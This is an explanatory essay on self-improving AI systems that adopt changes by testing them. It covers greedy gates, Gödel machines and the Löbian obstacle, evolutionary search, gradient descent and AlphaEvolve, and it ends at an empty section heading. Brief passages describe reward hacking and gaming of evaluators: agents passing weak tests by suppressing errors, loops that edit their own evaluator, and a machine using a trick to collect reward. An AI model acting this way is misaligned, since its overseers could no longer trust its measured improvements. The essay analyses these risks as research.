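# Self-improving systems that test their changes instead of proving them

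## What does it mean for a system to improve itself by trial?

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that a system helps produce a better version of itself. A language model may rewrite its own instructions, train on answers it generated earlier, or edit the code that connects it to its tools. Research on such systems has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% appeared in 2026, though its search method favoured recent work. In the survey's definition of self-improvement, "better" always means better according to some evaluator, which might be a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another model.

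Most self-improving systems that researchers have built improve by trial. They change something about themselves, measure the result, and keep the change if the measurement looks good.

### One round of the loop

A self-improvement loop has four parts. The proposer generates a candidate change. The evaluator scores the system with that change. The gate is the rule for adopting or rejecting the change based on its score. The incumbent is the version currently in use, which the candidate has to beat. The loop then repeats from whichever version won.

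One example is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. The model by itself only predicts text, and a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control code lets it work on a software project. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed. Suppose the evaluator consists of 60 programming tasks. In each task, the agent tries to repair a fault in a software project, and an automatic test passes or fails the repair.

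The incumbent solves 30 of the 60 tasks. The agent then acts as its own proposer. It reads the logs of its 30 failures and finds that in several of them its editing tool rewrote a whole file to change one line and damaged something else. So it edits the tool's code so that the tool replaces only the lines that need changing. On the same 60 tasks, the evaluator runs the new version, which solves 33.

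A greedy gate adopts any candidate whose measured score is higher than the current version's, so it would install the new tool at once. In the next round, the new version would look for its own faults.

The example simplifies a real system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code. Its changes included a finer-grained editing tool. The team tested each version on 10 tasks and then on 50 more. Only the leading versions went on to a full 200, because the randomness of language models makes scores on small sets unreliable. Their system keeps an archive of versions, while the example keeps a single incumbent. The archive changes where the next proposal starts, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust a score.

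Although the agent solved 33 tasks with the new tool and 30 without it, it isn't obvious that the gate should keep the tool. The net gain of three could be three new successes and no losses, or eleven new successes and eight losses. If the old version tried the 60 tasks again, it would probably not solve exactly the same 30. The 60 tasks are also a small sample of the work that people will eventually give the agent.

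### Proof or measurement

The Gödel machine, a design that Schmidhuber (2003) set out in *Gödel Machines*, rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. For the editing tool, the proof would have to cover the tool, the language model that uses it and the tasks still to come. Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement because they think it is impossible to meet in practice. They note that although more tools ought to help a coding agent, a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. The effect depends on the model's training and on the task, so reading the tool's code is not enough to predict it.

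The alternative to proving that a change helps is to run the new version and count the tasks it solves. Much of the appeal is that this requires no theory of why a change works, so a system can adopt a tool whose advantage nobody understands. But results from 60 tasks are only evidence of how the new version will do on other tasks.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate sound if it never accepts a change that fails to improve the system, and complete if it never rejects a change that does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that requires a valid proof is also sound, and far more useful than one that rejects everything, but it has to reject real improvements for which no proof exists. The greedy gate in the example is neither sound nor complete,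 because it can install a worse tool after a lucky run (a false acceptance) and reject a better one after an unlucky run.

### What the loop may change

An agent might alter more than its editing tool. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model's weights and the scaffold around them. Anything else the agent holds while it works, such as plans and notes on the current task, is temporary.

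The shallowest change affects only a single answer. The agent runs its repair, gets an error message and corrects the repair, but keeps nothing of the correction once the task is over. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with machines that learn by acting in the physical world, places such task-local adaptation at L0, the lowest level of a scale that runs to L3.

A change to the weights lasts. The agent could collect the repairs that passed their tests and train on them, so that it later succeeds at tasks it used to fail. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slow and expensive, with stable effects on everything the model does. A change to the scaffold, such as the new editing tool, also lasts, but it is quicker to make and easier to undo, and its benefits depend more on the context.

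The improver is the procedure that produces the improvements, as distinct from the system that does the tasks. In the example, it includes the agent's instructions for reading its failure logs and picking something to fix. If the agent rewrote those instructions, it would change every later round. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task agent, which solves problems, from a meta agent, which modifies agents, and they put both into one program that can edit itself. They argue that a fixed improver limits the system to what its design allows. Adding another system to improve the improver does not help, because that system would be fixed too.

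A loop may even alter its own evaluator. What counts as "better" then changes along with the system, and scores may rise only because the marking has become easier. The main distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the work in the 1,250 papers they cover is bounded.

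Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as self-improvement, and the term's meaning can shift even within a single work. In their history of the field, Ren and colleagues reserve it for systems that rewrite their own logic or learning algorithms. They therefore class Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which played better with experience but learned by a fixed method, as only an advanced learning system. Their formal definition is broader and includes a model whose weights are updated by an external training procedure, provided that the model's own behaviour produced the training signal.

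Stricter definitions look at what happens to the capacity for improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) separates three things:

- self-modification, which need not improve anything (some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection);
- weak self-improvement, which adapts a product to its users and surroundings;
- recursive or strong self-improvement, which can replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so more than once.

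*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea that recursive self-improvement must increase a system's ability to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

By that standard, correcting an answer does not count as self-improvement. Neither does ordinary training, in which a fixed algorithm outside the network adjusts the weights. *Hyperagents* points out that programs reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves, but their learning algorithm stayed as people had designed it. Training a system on its own successful answers is a halfway case, because the system supplies the training data but an outside algorithm still adjusts the weights.

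The editing tool is harder to classify. It is part of the scaffold, but the agent also uses it to edit its own code, so a better tool might make the next self-edit better. The result of 33 tasks out of 60 doesn't show whether it does. A change to the improver is strong self-improvement only if the new improver produces better changes than the old one would have produced from the same start with the same resources. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a system reaches L2 when its own revisions of the improvement procedure persist and govern later updates, and L3 only when tests confirm that the revised procedure yields larger gains.

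In practice, a self-improving system can change only part of its improvement loop. The agents in *Hyperagents* can rewrite their own improver, but in the main experiments they cannot change the underlying language model, the evaluation protocol or the rule that selects which version to modify next.

### What the score contains

The agent's 33 out of 60, or 55%, is a measured score. The designers care about its true score, which is the average it would get over all the tasks that matter and all its random runs if every result were graded without error. Nobody can observe the true score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an average over a whole population of tasks, and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as a finite sample from that population.

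Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, split the difference between the two scores into two sorts of error, so that

measured score = true score + bias + noise.

Noise is random error, which averages out with more measurement. In the example it has two sources. The language model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent solves somewhat different tasks each time. The result also depends on which 60 tasks happened to be chosen. Running the same 60 tasks ten times reduces only the error from the first source. To reduce the error from the choice of tasks, the evaluator needs to use more tasks.

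Bias is systematic error, and more measurement of the same kind does not remove it. Suppose that some of the automatic tests are so weak that a repair passes when it merely suppresses the error message. An agent that does this will pass on every run, so even a thousand runs will give the wrong figure. The gate is affected only by the difference in bias between the versions. If weak tests inflate the scores of the old and new tools equally, the inflation cancels out when 30 is subtracted from 33. The gate goes wrong when an edit raises the score by raising the bias, for instance by making error messages easier to suppress.

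The pass rate is also a proxy, a measurable score that the loop optimises in place of what its designers want. They want an agent that is useful to programmers, but they measure whether tests pass within a time limit. This measure doesn't cover whether anyone could maintain the resulting code, and it counts a correct repair as a failure if it takes too long. Moser and colleagues argue that something computable has to stand in for real improvement, because an automatic gate must finish and return a verdict, whereas real improvement depends on behaviour that may have no fixed limit. Any difference between the proxy and what the designers want enters the sum above as bias.

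After forty rounds on the same 60 tasks, the incumbent's score is partly luck, because each accepted edit had to beat the previous best, and a lucky score is more likely to do that. Designers therefore usually keep a held-out set of tasks, perhaps another 200, which they use only to check the result and never to propose or gate edits. If the edits help in general, the incumbent should also do better than the original system on those 200 tasks.

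If designers use the 200 held-out tasks to choose between two final versions, those tasks become part of the loop and are no longer an independent test. Fresh tasks also don't correct a biased grader, which is why Chen and colleagues ask for both the tasks and the grader to be independent. If the same weak tests grade the 200 new repairs, repairs that suppress error messages will still pass.

They also found that 60% of 90 studies describing their own systems as recursively self-improving met the condition on tasks, reporting results on tasks that had played no part in selection. However, an AI assistant did the first pass of classifying the studies. A human independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, and the share among the self-described systems in that sample was 45%. So perhaps half of this literature offers a clean check of whether the final system is better. Whether the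 improver is better is a further question.

Replacing proof with measurement raises two questions. The first is which guarantees are lost and which of them statistics can restore. The second is whether imperfect evaluation limits how far a system can improve itself. As an agent gets better, the remaining improvements may become smaller than the error in measuring them. If the system can't distinguish a real gain from luck, it will either adopt useless changes or stop adopting any. Testing on more tasks would make the measurement more precise, but it would take more resources and would not reduce bias.

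The second question matters because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than any person at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Each step depends on telling a better design from a worse one, so if evaluation fails at some level of ability, the explosion may stop there.

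## What does a Gödel machine promise, and what does the promise depend on?

Good's argument requires a reliable way to tell a better design from a worse one, and a proof would be the most reliable way. The Gödel machine is a plan for a system that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the new version would be better. Schmidhuber, then at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The machine similarly contains a complete description of its own code, so it can prove theorems about what that code will do.

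### Two programs and a set of axioms

A Gödel machine is a computer with a single life, which runs in discrete time steps up to some last step T. It receives inputs from its environment and sends outputs back, and some of the inputs count as rewards. The designer gives it a utility function, which can be anything that a formal language can express. The typical choice is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

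U = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T),

where t is the present step and r(t) is the reward at that step.

Two programs share the computer's time. One is a problem solver, which interacts with the environment and may do so poorly. It can be any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards). The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite of the machine's software together with a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

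The searcher starts from axioms, the statements it may use without proving them. Some describe the hardware, including rules such as "the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump". Others set rewards and costs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The environment axioms restrict how inputs may depend on the machine's outputs, and they can be as loose as "the environment follows some computable probability distribution" or as tight as a full forecast. The remaining axioms cover the utility function, ordinary mathematics including probability theory, and the machine's initial state, which includes its own code. Software can contain a full description of itself without paradox, just as a program can print its own code.

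To find proofs, the searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each builds a proof line by line with six permitted instructions, none of which can add an invalid line. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents as a theorem, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. So a Gödel machine can use observations as premises, but it can't rewrite itself based on observations alone.

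The searcher divides its time among techniques in proportion to their prior probabilities, which are lower for longer techniques. If a technique with probability P would find a proof in f steps, the whole search needs at most some fixed multiple of f/P steps. Computer scientists call this optimal because 1/P stays the same as the problems get harder, but 1/P can be enormous. In a language with 20 instructions, a technique ten instructions long has a probability of 1/20¹⁰, so the search might take ten trillion times as long as the technique alone. Schmidhuber answers that the searcher is part of the software, so the machine may replace it if it can prove that a better one is worth having.

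### The theorem that triggers a rewrite

The machine acts when the last line of a proof is what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation:

U(switch to the new code at time t) > U(keep the current code at time t).

The machine checks that enough time remains before t, waits until t, and then runs the new code, which may overwrite all of the old software, including the searcher.

The right-hand side distinguishes the design from ordinary trial and error. If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to solve problems and search, so the value of keeping that code includes every better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. Rewrite A would earn 2 points an hour but delete the searcher, for a total of 200 points. If the machine kept searching, it would find rewrite B after 10 hours, which earns 4 points an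 hour. Keeping the current code is therefore worth 10 + 90 × 4 = 370 points, so "switching to A is better" is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

If B were 70 hours away, waiting for it would earn only 70 + 30 × 4 = 190 points, and the machine would do better to install A. If B were 10 hours away and A left the searcher running at the same speed, the machine could install A at once and B later, for 380 points. A greedy gate would install A in every case, even when that left the machine stuck at 200 points.

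Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states this for any formalisable utility function, provided that the axioms are consistent (no contradiction follows from them). Whenever a target theorem causes the machine to rewrite itself, switching at that point has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Schmidhuber (2009) therefore claims in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that the method has no local maxima. A greedy method can stop at a design that is better than every other design within one step of it, but a target theorem already accounts for every later rewrite that the searcher might reach.

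The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. "Global" covers only the programs that this searcher could find in the time it has left. The proof of the theorem takes only a few lines because the target theorem already includes the comparison with waiting. Proving a target theorem is the hard part, because the machine has to show that nothing it might discover later is worth waiting for.

Sometimes that is easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either, and the time it takes to make the change is negligible compared with a lifetime of faster search. He also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change it can prove harmless. He imagines an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops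 close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now, and it can plan the details on the way.

### What a proof would deliver

An agent that tests its changes on 60 tasks gets an estimate of their effect. Proving a target theorem would give it five things, and a substitute for proof might provide only some of them.

- Every change is useful. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a false acceptance, however many times it rewrites itself. "Useful" means useful in expectation, so a proven change can still turn out badly through bad luck.
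- The comparison includes the cost of waiting and searching. Schmidhuber describes a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building itself faster hardware, having proved that its total expected reward will be higher as a result.
- The comparison also includes the effects on later self-changes. If a rewrite makes the machine worse at finding improvements, that loss lowers the value of switching. Schmidhuber argues that this removes the need for a separate system to improve the improver, and another to improve that one.
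- The machine doesn't need repeated trials. It has one life, and a full test of a long-term behaviour would use all of it, so it could test only one program. It can check a proof quickly, before it changes anything.
- One utility function governs every change, including changes to the searcher, the axioms and the utility function itself. The machine may adopt a new utility function only if the old one rates the switch as an improvement. It may even delete its searcher, for example when the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever.

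Proof removes the noise from the evaluation, but the utility function is still a proxy for what the designer wants. Under the reward axiom above, the machine earns 3 points whenever the two input bits are both 1, whatever the reason. If it could prove that some trick made the environment send those bits without the work the designer had in mind, using the trick would be the right choice according to its utility function.

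### When the guarantee holds

The theorem requires only that the axioms be consistent, but they must also be true to guarantee that a rewrite helps in practice. If the hardware axioms omit a fault in a memory chip, the machine can prove that a change is useful and be wrong. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware is prone to error. He suggests a probabilistic version of the machine, in which even statements about its own operation hold only with some probability.

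The designer also has to model the environment. Some critics doubt that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world. Schmidhuber replies that researchers regularly prove theorems about random processes, and that the machine's utility is already an expected value. His reply is sound, but limited. With suitable axioms, the machine could prove that an experiment is worth running, run it, and use the result as a premise, so relying on proof doesn't rule out trial. But what it proves holds only if the real environment is among those the axioms allow. Looser axioms are more likely to be true, but fewer theorems follow from them.

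A Gödel machine that can't prove any rewrite useful keeps its initial solver for life. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may concern useful rewrites. A machine with limited time will also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't much troubled by the undecidability results, because they concern infinite classes of cases and a real machine meets a limited number of events in its life. He adds that if a rewrite has no proof, humans "cannot do much either".

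His last reply is his weakest. It holds for guarantees, because nobody can guarantee an unprovable improvement, but people can still find improvements by trial.

### A search tool for a language-model agent

Nobody has built a Gödel machine around a modern learning system, and a small example shows why. Suppose a coding agent with a fixed language model considers adding a tool that searches a software project for a given word. Parts of the proof that this would help are feasible. The hardware axioms would be long but routine, an axiom can list the model's weights, and programmers know how to prove that a simple search program returns every line containing the word.

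The target theorem, however, is about the reward from all the agent's future work. To prove it, the machine would have to show that, on average across the projects people will bring, the model will call the tool at the right moments and use the results well. The weights determine how the model responds to any given input, but there is no known way to derive such a general statement from billions of weights. The machine could instead calculate the responses for one project after another, but that is testing. The average also depends on which projects people will bring, and nobody has a true axiom for that. Even then, the machine would have to show that installing this tool now beats waiting for a better one.

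Zhang and colleagues call such proofs impossible in practice "without restrictive assumptions about the system". That qualification matters for a different change to the same agent. If the agent already has the search tool and the rewrite only makes it faster, with identical output, the model receives the same text as before. The proof then doesn't depend on how well the model reads that text, and it comes close to Schmidhuber's example of the doubled subroutine. The feasible proofs are therefore mostly for changes that save time without changing behaviour, but most of what people want from a learning system is better behaviour. A stronger theorem prover would solve only part of this, because the axiom about future projects would still be missing.

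Schmidhuber answered the objection that automated theorem proving is too hard by pointing out that machines already played a large part in some important proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, and that people face the same limits. But he left open which useful theorems the designer should supply at the start so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. He is also a co-author of *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more recent system that tests its changes. The paper calls the original Gödel machine theoretically optimal but "practically challenging". It shows how to reproduce the original's decisions for coding agents, but only by assuming, among other things, that proofs use no resources and trials are repeatable, whereas the original design counts the resources that proofs use and allows for a machine that has only one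 life.

### Can the machine trust its own prover?

Self-reference would pose a further difficulty even if the agent were simple and its environment fully known. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analyses this difficulty, building on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

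Suppose an agent has a default action and takes an alternative only when it has proved that the alternative is at least as good. An outsider can see that this agent is safe, because it takes either the default or an action it has proved to be no worse, and what it proves is true. If the agent considers rewriting itself into a successor of the same design, it has to carry out the outsider's argument within its own formal system before it can approve the successor. That requires the principle "if my successor can prove a statement, the statement is true".

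Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules this out when the agent and its successor use the same formal system. The system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. An agent that uses standard mathematics therefore can't justify even a harmless rewrite by this argument. If its system could prove the principle for every S, it could prove everything, including 0 = 1, and the agent could justify any rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

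Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal example of the danger of too much trust. An agent's only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it doesn't press now, at the next step it will either press or have found a good argument that it will press later. Either way it reaches its goal, so it concludes that it can safely wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

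Fallenstein and Soares object that a Gödel machine can't prove that switching to new code is strictly better than keeping its current code. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were contradictory, its searcher could prove anything, and might happen to prove that the best possible program is worth installing. The machine therefore can't rule out that keeping its current code would lead to that program. Schmidhuber's defence against harmful later rewrites is that the machine must prove the first rewrite good, taking into account all those that follow. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine can't find that proof because it would have to prove that its own prover is reliable, so it would avoid bad changes only by making no changes.

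In some extreme cases their argument looks too strong. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the highest possible reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, while the machine's solver is still busy with a long set-up phase. Pressing the lever now is better than anything the searcher might find later, whether or not its axioms are consistent, because no program can exceed the maximum reward and every delay loses some of it. But the difficulty is real when the value of waiting depends on what the searcher will find, which is normal for a system that is supposed to keep improving.

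Partial solutions exist. An agent can start with a strong formal system and give each successor a slightly weaker one, which it can prove trustworthy. Each rewrite uses up one step, so an agent with seven steps available can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, but only for statements of a limited form, such as "up to any given time, the AI does not destroy the world". Replacing proofs with probabilities didn't solve the problem either, since an early system of that kind ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

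### How far the builders got

Schmidhuber and his colleague Bas Steunebrink tried to build a Gödel machine, and published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* in 2011. In a later interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described Sleight, a programming system he had written in which a running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is currently doing. On an ordinary desktop computer, a Sleight program has about 50 million opportunities a second to stop and inspect itself. It can easily cripple itself by changing itself, but it can't crash the underlying system. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

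For the proofs, he was still working out how to describe the rules of Sleight inside a program that runs on Sleight. That description would serve as the machine's hardware axioms. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they usually assume that the thing they reason about doesn't change, and here it would be a running program that contains the prover.

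Steunebrink doubted that anyone would get far by writing an "ultimate algorithm", starting it and leaving it to run. He expected people would need to spend a lot of time with such systems as they grew, testing them occasionally, as schools test children, and correcting them where necessary. As a hedge, he was also working on a second architecture, AERA, which he and his partners meant to grow from a small initial program.

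## How do evolution, gradient descent and program search improve systems?

While Steunebrink worked on his proof searcher, most progress in machine learning came from methods that prove little or nothing about the systems they produce. In evolution, gradient descent and program search, people write a fixed improver, run it on a system from outside and keep the result. The three methods lose different amounts of the Gödel machine's guarantee, and gradient descent loses less than one might expect.

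### Evolution

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs. In each round it copies some of them with small random changes, scores the copies and discards some designs, usually the weaker ones. Because the changes are random, the method needs no theory of the problem and can be applied to anything that someone can score. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, each carrying a radio antenna whose crooked wire shape came from such a search.

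Selection depends only on a design's current score. A change survives if it helps immediately, even if it blocks a better change later, and a harmful change tends to die out even if two more changes would have made it valuable. Evolution has no equivalent of the Gödel machine's target theorem, so a search that always keeps only its best design can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves.

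A population helps because it keeps some inferior designs. Suppose a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and copying flips each choice with probability 1/100. Three particular flips together would improve the current design, but any one or two of them alone would make it worse. A search that keeps only the best design must get all three flips in a single copy, which happens about once in 2.7 million tries. If the population keeps the weaker intermediate designs, the flips can arrive one at a time, and each takes about 270 tries from the right parent. The population also uses tries on weak designs that lead nowhere, but it still needs fewer tries as long as the total stays below 2.7 million.

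Evolutionary search can protect inferior designs in several ways. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites sorts designs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program with a mediocre score competes only with other short programs.

These methods have weak guarantees. If the algorithm never discards its best design and the score is repeatable, the best score can't fall. Günter Rudolph proved in 1994 that a standard genetic algorithm, which can lose its best design, does not converge to the global optimum, while a version that always keeps the best one eventually finds it. But this may take impractically long, and random guessing also finds the optimum eventually. If the score is noisy, even the first guarantee fails, because the design with the best recorded score may only have been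 lucky.

### Gradient descent and the descent lemma

Random changes are a slow way to improve a neural network with billions of weights. Gradient descent instead calculates, for every weight at once, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the training loss, a number that measures the network's errors on its training examples. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With w for the weights, f(w) for the loss, ∇f(w) for its gradient (the list of slopes) and η for the step size,

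new w = w − η ∇f(w).

This step comes with a proof. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Then for any two settings w and v of the weights,

f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2) ‖v − w‖².

The middle term is the change that the slope predicts, and the last is the most that curvature can add to it. Putting the gradient step in place of v gives the descent lemma:

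f(new w) ≤ f(w) − η (1 − Lη/2) ‖∇f(w)‖².

If the step size η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive, so every step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. For example, the loss f(w) = 2w² has slope 4w, so L is 4 and the step size must stay below 0.5. Starting at w = 1, where the loss is 2, a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 0.72. A step size of 0.6 overshoots the minimum, moving w to −1.4 and raising the loss to 3.92.

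Basic gradient descent therefore has no gate that compares the new weights with the old ones, because the lemma already proves that each step is an improvement. This proof is far easier to get than the one a Gödel machine would need, but it covers only the training loss.

The guaranteed decrease at each step doesn't ensure that gradient descent finds the global optimum. Adding up the decreases shows that the gradient must come close to zero at some point, but a point with zero gradient can be the lowest point of all, the bottom of a shallow valley or a level pass between two valleys. The final weights depend on the starting weights.

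It also doesn't cover performance on new examples. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and other researchers showed this in 2017 by training image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the training labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. So engineers also measure a network on held-out examples and often keep the version that scores best on them, which brings back a gate and its errors.

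Even the claim about training loss depends on conditions that are rarely met in practice. Computing the exact gradient requires all the training data, so engineers estimate it from a small random batch, and an individual step can then raise the loss. The value of L is also unknown in practice. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with exact gradients and tracked the curvature. It typically rose to about 2/η, the limit in the lemma, and hovered there. The loss then fluctuated in the short run but kept falling in the long run, so gradient descent often works even where the lemma doesn't guarantee that it will.

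### Architecture search

Gradient descent needs a slope, and many design choices don't have one. A network's architecture, for example, is a set of separate options for its layers, their operations and the connections between them. From about 2016, researchers tried to automate the choice of architecture with an outer loop that proposes one, trains it by gradient descent and scores the result.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google (2019) used evolution to design image classifiers in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. They kept a population of 100 neural network architectures. In each round they drew 25 at random, copied the best of these with one small change, trained the copy briefly and measured its accuracy on held-out pictures. Then they removed the oldest architecture, whatever its score. An architecture that scored well because of a lucky training run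 was therefore soon removed, and its design lasted only if its modified copies also scored well when trained. The search trained 20,000 networks and used 450 graphics processors for a week. A larger version of the best architecture correctly identified 83.9% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which was a record at the time.

The same team also tried random search, which picks architectures without learning from earlier ones. On a smaller image test, it reached an error of about 4%, against about 3.5% for evolution, a modest gain for a more elaborate method. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, sampled architectures at random and stopped unpromising training runs early. They did at least as well as a leading search method on both of their benchmarks, one in image recognition and one in language modelling.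 This is probably because people had already chosen the options so well that most combinations worked, so much of the credit for the early results belongs to the people who chose those options.

Searching a fixed set of design options is still useful for fitting a network to a particular phone or chip, but designers of large language models mostly modify one family of architectures by hand. In the newer approach, a language model edits the code that defines the network, so the search isn't limited to a fixed set.

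### The AlphaEvolve loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies that idea to programs in general. Its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve edits whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

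The user gives AlphaEvolve an initial program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. Markers in the code show which parts AlphaEvolve may change. In each round, a component called the prompt sampler picks one program as the parent and several others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs and their scores. It combines these programs and their scores into a prompt with the user's instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers. A language model can also suggest additions to the instructions, and these additions evolve in a separate database.

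The 2025 system sent the prompt to a mixture of two models: the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplied many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied occasional better ones. The model usually answers with edits that each quote some existing lines and give their replacement. In one illustration, it doubles the number of blocks of layers in an image classifier from three to six to give it more capacity, and also switches to a different training algorithm. A random mutation would almost never produce a coherent change of that size.

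The evaluator then runs the new program. It can start with easy test cases and drop programs that fail them, which saves time when a full evaluation takes 100 hours of computing. If the user supplies several scores, the search often does better even on the one score the user cares about. Novikov and colleagues suspect this is because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples. The results go back into the database, which uses a mixture of MAP-Elites and islands to select what to show the model next.

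For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer. Each program starts with the best answer so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Its score depends on the size of the improvement. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. The best early programs tend to make large improvements to poor answers, and later ones make fine adjustments.

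### Matrices, data centres and a Gemini kernel

The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because programs can apply the method repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix, so the number of operations for an n×n matrix grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues note that they don't work on blocks in this way, except for one with 47 that works only in binary arithmetic.

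AlphaEvolve reached the result by improving a gradient-descent program. It started from a standard optimiser that looks for ways to multiply matrices in few steps, and in 15 successive edits it changed the optimiser, the loss and the random starting values. The score combined the lowest number of multiplications found with the share of random starts that reached it, so a program could improve its score without setting a record. The evaluator rounded each solution's numbers to whole or half values, so the final method is exact and anyone can verify it. Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon removed the need for complex numbers.

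The data-centre result rests on measurement. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the same for memory. The last two terms penalise imbalance. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3, but one on which it would take 10% of the processors and 50% of the memory scores −5.8. The team evolved the formula in a simulator built from past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that had played no part in the search, and then installed it across Google's machines. Measurements afterwards agreed with the simulator, and on average the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's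 computing resources. Borg had already established that every machine on the list could run the job, so a poor formula could only waste capacity.

The third result is a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on specialised chips. Training Gemini involves huge matrix multiplications, which the kernel splits into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing tiles, and the evaluator timed each version on Google's own AI chips. The team used half of the matrix shapes for the search and held out the rest. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

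Outsiders can check the 48-multiplication result themselves, but they have to rely on Google's own figures for the scheduler and the kernel. To guard against obvious errors, the team tested both on held-out data and checked the scheduler again after deployment.

### The study with Terence Tao

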